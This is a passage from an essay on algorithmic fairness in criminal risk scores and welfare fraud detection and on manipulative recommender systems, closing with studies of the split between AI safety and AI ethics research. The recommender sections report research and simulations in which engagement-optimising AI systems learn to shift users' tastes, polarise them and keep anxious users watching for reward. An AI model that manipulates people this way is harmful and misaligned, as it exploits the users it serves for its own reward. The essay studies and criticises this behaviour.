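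Elzayn and Goldin tested this on the COMPAS data by training models on more and more facts about each defendant. As the models became more accurate, total unfairness fell by about the amount the formula predicts. They also tried existing methods for making models fairer, which tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing another. When these methods made the predictions less accurate, total unfairness rose.

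Greater accuracy often brings greater fairness, and a county that buys a more accurate score has less unfairness to divide between miscalibration and imbalance. But the formula does not determine how it should be divided. The total is also a net figure, so unfairness to Black defendants in one part of the range can cancel out unfairness to white defendants in another. A small total therefore does not show that the score treats everyone well.

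Risk scores are still far from predicting reoffending perfectly. ProPublica found that COMPAS correctly ranks the risk of two randomly chosen defendants about 64% of the time. A model that Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained to predict violent crime in Broward County scored 0.75 on a similar measure, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. Some of what decides whether people reoffend, such as losing a job or meeting an old friend, has not yet happened when they fill in the questionnaire.

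Some unfairness is an ordinary engineering fault. ProPublica reported that, among people with high scores, police rearrested 61.2% of the men but only 47.5% of the women. A high score therefore overstated women's risk compared with men's, and judges who relied on it may have detained some women needlessly. Northpointe sold a version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Correcting the fault would make the score more accurate and fairer to women, although it would mean scoring women and men differently.

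### Arrests and crimes

All these calculations count an arrest as a crime and no arrest as good behaviour. Chouldechova points out that this could make tests of fairness misleading. According to the FBI, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some of the people researchers count as not reoffending probably did reoffend.

This would matter less if police caught offenders from every group equally often. Suppose instead that 400 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000, but police patrol the first group's neighbourhoods more heavily. They catch 300 offenders from the first group and only 200 from the second. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would label 300 people in the first group and 200 in the second as high-risk. Checking it against the arrest records would reveal no errors, and it would meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions.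 Yet someone who will reoffend would have a 75% chance of a high-risk label in the first group and a 50% chance in the second.

A better algorithm cannot correct this unfairness, because it would still predict arrests rather than crimes. More arrest records from the same patrols would not help either. Researchers would need other evidence of who commits crimes, and reliable evidence of that kind is scarce.

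The difference between the base rates in Broward County could come partly or wholly from policing, or it could reflect a real difference in offending. ProPublica's data can't distinguish between these explanations. Even a real difference might result from past injustice, for instance if discrimination in hiring had pushed people into crime. The score would then be accurate, but a court that relied on it would add to a disadvantage that the defendants did not create.

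### Are unequal error rates unfair?

The impossibility theorem creates a moral dilemma only if fairness requires all the conditions. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that it does not. He imagines people who each receive a coin at random. The coins are weighted, and each has a label that gives its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into one of two rooms, and someone predicts how each coin will land by reading its label. If the chance of heads is above 50%, the prediction is heads. Suppose that the coins land in exactly the expected proportions:

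| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |

No one could make better predictions, and these do not depend on which room a person is in. Hedden concludes that they are perfectly fair. Their error rates still differ between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal, because most people in room B have coins that are hard to predict. Of the 11 statistical criteria that Hedden examines, the predictions satisfy only calibration within groups. He infers that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

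Hedden does not claim that courts treat Black defendants fairly. Unequal error rates may still be evidence of a problem, and a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision. He suggests that the best remedy may lie outside the algorithm, such as reforming criminal justice or using different cut-offs for different groups.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example differs from real risk scores in a morally important way. Someone can find a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing that coin many times. A court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant and count the crimes, so the score has to come from the records of other people who resemble the defendant. Viganò and colleagues think people have a right, though not an absolute one, to be treated as individuals. A practice that judges them by other people's behaviour may therefore have to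 meet extra conditions, such as equal error rates.

This reply shows that the coin example does not settle the matter, but it does not show that fairness requires equal error rates. Hedden also has a version without coins, in which he takes any perfectly calibrated score for something like reoffending and again assigns people to rooms at random. Such a score could well draw on other people's records, and unequal error rates between the rooms still would not seem to treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

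A better reply may be that nobody has policed the people in room A more heavily or refused them jobs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for others. They think this matters especially when the difference results from earlier injustice. This is a reason to care about unequal accuracy between races that does not apply to the rooms.

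Calibration, the one criterion that survives Hedden's argument, is not enough to make a score fair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who wants to release every white defendant. Suppose 20% of defendants of each race would reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk score of 30% or more. The official uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores these records for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated for both races, yet the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones.

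Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, also denies that calibration makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Each defendant belongs to many groups, so a score could be calibrated for Black and white defendants, and for men and women, but still overstate the risk of young Black women. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) concludes that fairness requires calibration only in some contexts.

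Deborah Hellman, who wrote the Encyclopedia's entry, treats it as a warning sign when the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups. In Broward County, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, but only about 0.8 among white defendants. This difference could mean that the county cared less about wrongly jailing Black people, but different base rates alone can also produce it. It is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of unfairness, and the same seems true of ProPublica's figures.

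### The cost in crime and in jail

Risk scores are a public safety tool. Giving a low score to someone who then attacks a neighbour is a safety failure. On the broad-safety view, so is jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Disputes about error rates are therefore partly about who should bear which harm.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what it would cost in crime to satisfy three definitions of fairness in Broward County. They used records of 3,377 defendants and assumed that the county would always detain 30% of them. Without any fairness requirement, the county would prevent the most violent crime by applying one cut-off to everybody. To satisfy the definitions, it would need different cut-offs for different races:

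| Requirement | Increase in violent crime | Share of people in detention who are low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates for each race | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of earlier convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low-risk" here describes anyone the county would have released under the single cut-off. Crime increases because the number of jail places is fixed, so for each lower-risk white defendant the county detains to even out the rates, it releases a higher-risk Black defendant.

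The single cut-off also has a drawback, because under it the county would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among defendants who would not commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trace these gaps partly to earlier arrests, which strongly predict reoffending and are more common among Black defendants.

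The estimates assume that the county detains the same number of people overall. If it detained fewer, it could reduce false positives among Black defendants without jailing more white ones, but crime would rise further. The calculation also leaves out longer-term effects, such as how months in jail affect defendants' families and their own later behaviour, and it uses arrests to measure violent crime. With those limits, the estimated effect of equal false positive rates is about seven more violent crimes for every 100 that released defendants would otherwise commit. Engineers can estimate that increase, but the county has to judge whether equal rates justify it.

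A county that ignored race altogether would still face a similar choice, much as a carmaker does when it decides how readily a car should brake. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as a false positive. If a false negative is k times as costly, detaining a defendant with probability p of reoffending reduces the expected cost when

pk > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + k)

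With k = 2.6, the court should detain anyone whose risk is above 28%. With k = 15, it should detain anyone above 6%, which would jail far more people based on the same scores.

Sylvester and Raff worry that arguments about the best definition of fairness discourage companies from acting. They would welcome any reasonable definition, since some fairness is better than none and a company can revise its choice later. That is sensible advice for a company that has never checked its product for unfairness. But a poor choice can hurt people. For example, a county could equalise detention rates by jailing more white defendants.

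Sometimes a county can reduce the conflict without changing the score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention giving defendants social support after release, or supervising them outside jail. False negatives would do less harm if these measures prevented some crimes, and false positives would do less harm if fewer defendants went to jail. The purpose of the score also matters, because a false positive that leads to an unnecessary offer of help is much less serious than one that leads to a month in jail.

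### Risk scores in use

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the statistical properties of algorithms are only loosely connected to what happens to people, and that researchers should study the organisations that use them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe two trials that did so. In Virginia, researchers randomly assigned some pretrial agencies to adopt supervision guidelines that used a risk score. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released before trial, and those released were less risky on average. In Philadelphia, the probation department used a risk score to reduce the demands on people on parole, without a significant increase in reoffending.

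These results matter because the alternative to a risk score is usually an official's unaided judgement, which may be less accurate. But officials can also undo the effects of a fair score, and an audit of the score alone would miss this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports research by Albright in which judges demanded cash bail when the score-based recommendation did not call for it, and did so more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

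Risk scores also differ in the errors they make. Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, studied the VPRAI, a pretrial score developed in Virginia. They estimated that it almost never wrongly classed someone as likely to reoffend or miss a court date, but that the share of true risks it caught differed by race. The main complaint about COMPAS was false positives, which can put people in jail, whereas the racial difference in the VPRAI is in false negatives, which benefit the person scored but may harm others if that person reoffends. These are estimates from a statistical model, since nobody can observe what a person in jail would have done outside.

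### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair score

Welfare offices use similar scores to decide whom to investigate for fraud. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) describes a system in Rotterdam that gave higher scores to people who spoke little Dutch. A person's score could also rise if they seemed shy to a social worker. People did not know whether or why the system had singled them out, but they could face intrusive investigations and lose their benefits.

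Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems. Its system, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information to select welfare applications for further investigation. An employee then checked each selection, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The city followed recommended practice for responsible AI, spent heavily and tested the system for bias. Three news organisations later obtained several versions of the model, along with data on how it had assessed real applicants. One of them, MIT Technology Review, published the results in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

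Amsterdam revised Smart Check after the first tests showed bias, then tried the new version on live applications. According to a summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained in this pilot, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city had found Smart Check neither fair nor effective enough, so Amsterdam did not give up an accurate system for the sake of equality.

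A model can pass a fairness test on old records and fail on new applicants. The people who apply may have changed, or the old records may cover only the people whom officials chose to investigate, in which case they have the same weakness as arrest records. Chance can also distort test results. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that auditors often compare single figures that are unreliable for small groups. Suppose a model's actual false positive rate is 20% for both men and women, and an auditor checks 50 honest applicants of each sex. The two measured rates will differ by 10 percentage points or more about a quarter of the time. With samples this small, an auditor could easily try to correct a nonexistent bias or miss a real one.

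The pilot did what a safety trial should do by exposing the problem before the city relied on the system more widely. Amsterdam still has to decide which welfare applications to investigate, and its caseworkers may make equally uneven mistakes. The city will not find out unless it tests their decisions as carefully as it tested Smart Check.

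## Manipulative recommendation: a safety failure, an ethical failure or both?

A court's risk score can change how likely a defendant is to reoffend only if a judge acts on it. A recommender system also predicts what people will do, but it acts on its own predictions many times a day, and its recommendations can change what people do next.

### Learning from clicks and watch time

Large platforms mostly rank posts and videos by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that a user will click, reply, share or keep watching. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they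 would like it or comment on it.

Such a system typically works in a loop:

1. The platform records what it showed each user and how they responded.
2. Developers train a model on these records to predict how a user will respond to a new item.
3. The software multiplies each predicted response by a weight and adds up the results to give the item a score.
4. The user sees the items with the highest scores, and their responses become training data for the next round.

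Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a reply 10. A friendly post has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An insulting post has a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65. The insulting post ranks higher, although fewer people like it and many of the replies may be angry. The company chose the weights, perhaps without thinking about insults.

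### Planning ahead

That system is short-sighted because it picks whatever it predicts will get the best response now. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward over time. YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have worked on such recommenders. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note that one of the original aims was to reduce clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but may discourage the user from returning.

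Planning ahead also gives a recommender an incentive to change the user's taste. Suppose it chooses two batches of videos, one after the other. Batch A gets 5 clicks each time it is shown. Batch B gets only 3, but it shifts the user's taste so that the next batch gets 9. Showing B first therefore gets 12 clicks in total, compared with 10 for showing A twice.

| First choice | Clicks now | Clicks on the next item | Total |
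|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A again | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B, then an item that suits the new taste | 3 | 9 | 12 |

A short-sighted recommender picks A and a planner picks B. Planners usually discount later rewards by multiplying the second figure by a number γ between 0 and 1. The planner then picks B if 3 + 9γ is more than 5 + 5γ, that is, if γ is above 0.5.

The clicks do not show whether the change is good for the user. B could be a beginner's chess lesson that is dull at first but leads to years of pleasure. It could also be a video that makes a teenager worry about her weight, so that she clicks on nine more about dieting. The planner picks B in both cases because it is rewarded only for clicks.

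A company can end up with B even if all its software is short-sighted. Suppose its engineers test two versions of the feed for three months and keep the one that people use more. If one version makes users more anxious, and anxious users scroll more, the engineers will keep that version without knowing why people used it more. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and adjustment can favour long-term manipulation in this way.

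### Simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested the incentive on simulated users. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near the same point. The users drifted towards tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users whose tastes lay in two parts of the circle also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there.

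The planning recommender pushed users away from their original tastes and gathered them in one region. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers scored the items that users chose in three ways:

| Recommender | By users' tastes at the time (engagement) | By their original tastes | By the tastes they would have developed from random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
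| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, trained to do well on all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary planner got the most engagement, but the items it recommended had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The planner in the last row kept people much closer to those tastes, as one would expect, since its training rewarded that. It also got about 30% less engagement than the ordinary planner, a loss that would matter to a company that depends on advertising.

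Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a planner would act on its incentive, and they do not claim that real people would respond in the same way. Their standard for a harmless change is also cautious. People's tastes often change for the better, and a recommender that kept everyone as they were would never help anyone learn something new, such as chess.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use "user tampering" to mean a recommender manipulating someone's opinions to get more engagement later. They simulated political news, with software that made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source and received a reward for each click. It trained on five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking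 on any other. The researchers also built in a polarising effect, based loosely on studies of real people, in which a post from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side afterwards.

The software learned a strategy with three stages. It first showed left-wing users mainly centrist and left-wing posts, and their responses revealed their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on but which made them more partisan. For roughly the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing posts, which now got more clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The polarising effect did not work on centrists, who mostly got what they already liked.

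The timing follows from the expected number of clicks. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3 (0.4 − 0.1). If it raises the chance of each later click by 2 percentage points, it increases the expected total only when more than 15 recommendations remain (0.3 ÷ 0.02).

Polarising people brought in few extra clicks. A crude program that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck to whichever source had done best, got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because their software kept settling on the harmful strategy even though a less harmful one did about as well. But the result also suggests that a company could sometimes prevent tampering without losing many clicks.

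The remedies also have drawbacks. Developers could reward the software for the clicks that a fixed model of the user's old tastes predicts, so that changing the user would not increase its reward. But someone who became interested in politics through friends would still see few political posts.

Both simulations show that software can learn to change people's tastes when doing so increases its reward. They cannot show how often changing tastes would increase the reward on a real platform, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react.

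### Can software without intentions manipulate?

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering an ethical and safety concern. Whether it is also manipulation depends on what manipulation requires, and philosophers disagree about that even when only people are involved. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss four possible marks:

- Incentive: influencing people in some way increases the reward that the system gets in training.
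- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is influencing them.
- Harm: people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Each mark alone covers too much, as some examples show:

| Case | Incentive | Intent, in the planning sense | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
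| A news feed makes users more partisan to get later clicks | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, if partisanship is bad for them |
| A short-sighted feed puts an angry post first | Yes | Doubtful | Partly | Perhaps |
| Maths software that a pupil has chosen sets exercises in the order that teaches best | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| A new feed tries out videos at random, and one upsets somebody | No | No | Yes | Yes |

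The maths software has to change what pupils believe to be useful, but few people would call it manipulative. A random choice doesn't seem manipulative either, even if it turns out badly. The partisan news feed differs from both because it selects content for its effect on people, without their knowledge or agreement.

Software can meet this description without having a mind. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a test that depends only on what the software does under different conditions. The test trains a copy of the recommender in a hypothetical world where posts have no effect on anyone's tastes. If the copy doesn't show right-wing posts to left-wing users, the original was showing them because of their effect on taste. The test would be hard to carry out on a real platform, because nobody can switch off the effect of posts on real people, and companies rarely let outsiders examine their systems.

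Many people will still want to reserve "manipulation" for beings that intend it, in which case the company might be the manipulator. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes several ways to attribute intention, including looking at the aims of the designers or of the product. One can also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases, rather than whether it was intended. Some philosophers think even a person can manipulate without planning to, by pursuing an aim while being reckless about how they achieve it.

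A company's knowledge of the harm it causes can make its ethical failure much worse without changing the safety failure. Suppose a company launches a planning recommender in January. In June its researchers discover that the software makes anxious teenagers more anxious, because they then watch more, and the managers leave it running. The teenagers are in the same danger in May as in July. In May the harm may be the result of an accident or carelessness, but by July the managers are knowingly making money from the teenagers' anxiety.

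Covertness is a less reliable sign of manipulation than it seems. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence and accept it are being persuaded, while those who know about it and do not accept it are being coerced. But plenty of adults know that autoplay keeps them up at night, wish it didn't, and watch another episode anyway. This is neither persuasion nor coercion, because nobody has convinced them that sleep is unimportant or threatened them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, although it considers covertness a good rough indicator.

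### Experiments on real platforms

Researchers have run several experiments on Twitter and X. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm chose for each person, and the researchers requested from Twitter the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

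The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much tweets ordinarily vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about that side. Overall, participants wanted to see the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the recent tweets, but they wanted its political choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so what held their attention differed from what they said they wanted.

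Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Giving people what they ask for would therefore remove some of the anger but might leave them hearing mostly from people who agree with them. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

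This experiment compared tweets at a single moment, so it could not show whether the feed changes people. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested that during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four. For a week, a browser extension moved flagged posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others', while control groups saw no such changes. The study was completed by 1,256 people. Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they removed no posts, partly because of concerns about censorship.

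People rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it about 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it about 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to roughly three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while using X, but the effect had worn off by the final survey.

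In that 2024 version of the study, neither change significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they shared posts. A sample of this size could have missed a small loss of business. Still, a platform could apparently make its users a little less hostile without losing many of them.

The longest of these experiments tested X's own algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid American users in the summer of 2023 to keep either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, with a random draw deciding which. A total of 4,965 people finished. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and some of these now had to switch:

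| Users who began with the chronological feed | Kept it | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction. The shift seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents. Switching it on did not significantly affect which party people supported, how they felt about the other party, or their well-being.

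Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow, so those activists' posts stayed in their feeds. This could also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect when users switched to a chronological feed. But people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently from people who don't.

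### Predictable or extreme?

Stuart Russell has argued that software that maximises clicks will learn to make people more predictable, possibly by making their views more extreme, since people with extreme views are easier to predict. The experiments support parts of this argument. Ranking by engagement selected angrier and more partisan posts than users had asked for, and feeds changed people's feelings and opinions within weeks.

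The evidence that feeds make people more extreme is weaker. Moving hostile posts up the feed made people colder towards their opponents, but the researchers, not X, chose those posts. When Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm, opinions moved to the right and hostility between parties did not change. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts in general got more than other posts. This suggests that a feed designed to maximise clicks would show people more political posts without favouring hostile ones. For YouTube, Milli and colleagues cite research in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites rather than recommendations.

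None of the three experiments measured whether people became more predictable or showed that the software had chosen posts for their effect on later clicks. X's conservative slant might come from what its users clicked on or from decisions by its owner. Gauthier and colleagues' finding resembles the two-item example in one respect, because early recommendations changed whom people followed and so what they saw later. Researchers would need access to the company's system to show that an algorithm selected posts for that purpose.

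### Banned techniques, risky designs and negligent products

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The ban applies only when the technique has the aim or effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

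Covertness, intent and harm all appear in this definition. A distorting effect is enough even if nobody aimed at it, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent, and according to the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while the law was still a draft, proposes reading intent in the planning sense so that it could apply to software. A feed that planned to make teenagers anxious might then fall under the ban. X's effect on opinions about Ukraine probably would not, because it is hard to identify a significant harm to the people whose opinions changed.

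Europe has relied more on another law, the Digital Services Act, to act against addictive design. This law works more like safety engineering. The largest platforms must assess the risks their services create, including risks to children and to mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must cover recommender systems. The European Commission does not have to prove that anyone meant to manipulate users.

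In 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok, partly over addictive design. It also investigated TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos, and TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law.

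In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided that Meta and Google had harmed a woman, now 20, who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from the age of nine. As Duffy (2026) reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, the jury found that the companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused substantial harm. The case was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to go to trial. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

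The woman's lawyers focused on how the platforms worked, not on what other people had posted there. Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) lists recommendation algorithms, autoplay and constant notifications among the features she blamed for her depression, severe distress about her body and suicidal thoughts. According to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), no jury had previously treated social media apps as defective products.

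A court might also find a carmaker at fault for negligent design and failure to warn. But the jury also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and it awarded $3 million in punitive damages on top of $3 million in compensation. It therefore treated the case as both a safety failure and a moral wrong.

The verdict is weaker evidence about recommenders in general, because it concerns one person's history and the jury did not have to separate the effect of recommendations from that of notifications or autoplay. Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is complex and that nobody can link it to a single app. Google argued that YouTube is a streaming platform, not social media. Both companies said they would appeal. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports.

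The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million, a far larger sum. But that case was mainly about Meta's failure to protect children from sexual predators, so it is less relevant to whether feeds manipulate people.

### The judgement of 2016

In 2016, Varshney and Alemzadeh did not count media recommendation as a safety issue because they reasoned that it causes no immediate and severe harm, and that companies can test their systems on so many clicks that little uncertainty remains. The Los Angeles jury accepted that the harm had been substantial, though it built up over years.

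Their point about testing is the more doubtful of the two. With data on a billion clicks, a company can predict very precisely how many clicks the next video will get, but not whether the viewer will sleep. In the two-item example, more data of the same kind would only make the company more certain that B gets 12 clicks and A gets 10. To find out whether B is bad for people, the company would have to measure something else, such as their sleep, or ask them months later whether they are glad that their tastes have changed.

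Varshney and Alemzadeh may still be right about most recommendations. A bad film suggestion wastes an evening, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on average well-being after seven weeks. But an average can barely change even when a few people are seriously harmed. Suppose a feed badly damages the health of one user in 1,000. An experiment with 5,000 people would include about five such users, too few to change the average noticeably, while on a platform with 100 million users the feed would harm 100,000. The participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were also adults, so it provides little evidence about how Instagram affects a nine-year-old.

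### Harm without manipulation, and manipulation without harm

A recommender can harm someone without manipulating them. Suppose a man who has stopped drinking keeps seeing beer advertisements because he used to click on them, and he starts drinking again. The software relied on a record of his old tastes and was not designed to change them. This is a safety failure if the company should have prevented it, for instance by letting people block alcohol advertisements.

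Suppose the owner of a platform adjusts its feed so that users slowly come to favour a particular candidate. They lose no sleep or money, and they are as happy as before. Most would be angry if they found out, because someone has used their attention to change their minds without asking. On the separate-properties view, this is an ethical failure but need not be a safety failure. Supporters of the broad-safety view can count it as harm only if people have an interest in controlling how their opinions form. This interest is more natural to recognise than an interest in what an unread court file says, because the feed changes what people believe and how they vote.

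A feed that makes a teenager anxious so that she will keep watching is both a safety failure and an ethical failure. The company could stop harming her by limiting how many upsetting videos she sees, and engineers could check whether she sleeps better. Even if she did, she would still have an ethical complaint if the feed kept secretly shaping her tastes for the company's benefit.

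## What follows from dividing research and law between safety and ethics

A platform that wanted to stop its feed from harming teenagers could have psychologists measure the harm and engineers change the ranking, but somebody would also have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. These tasks require different skills, so dividing work between safety and ethics is not a fault in itself. It becomes one if each field leaves a shared problem to the other, or if the law offers a remedy for only half of that problem.

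### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the division by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. They labelled authors according to their papers and linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with a single paper. Of these links, 83.1% joined two people from the same field.

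The method produces part of this result. It labels authors by their papers, so writing a safety paper together moves both coauthors towards the safety label. If each has published only one other paper, the joint paper makes up half of each record. Roytburg and Miller found significantly less clustering when they shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling also breaks the connection between a joint paper and its authors' labels. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the same calculation for two other fields, such as computer vision and speech recognition.

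People who work in both fields make up 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network, but the published percentages don't seem to count them as a separate group. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% stay within safety, and among those involving an ethics researcher, 68.2% stay within ethics. For every 100 links between the fields, that implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, stay within one field. Roytburg and Miller apparently either left out the people who work in both or assigned each of them to one field.

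The divide is smaller by their measure of distance. A chain of up to five co-authorships connects 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

### Papers that ignore the other field

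Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences with that of 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field, and again on how much it combined ideas from both. They classed a paper as disengaged if both scores were below 3, and 95.4% of the papers were. Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them and 32 attacked the other field.

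Many "disengaged" papers have no reason to mention the other field, so the label does not necessarily imply a refusal to engage. For example, a study of surnames in Indian loan applications need not discuss whether a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off. The category also includes papers that cite the other field in passing. About 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers referred to the other field at least once.

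The scores also depend on judgement. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the language model was modest at first. It improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the improved agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found problems that both fields study:

- Transparency: ethics researchers ask whether a rejected applicant can understand and challenge a decision, while safety researchers look inside models to predict and control what they do.
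- Evaluation: both doubt that standard tests measure what their makers claim.
- Learning human values: both try to work out what people want from AI systems, and how to make the systems act on it.

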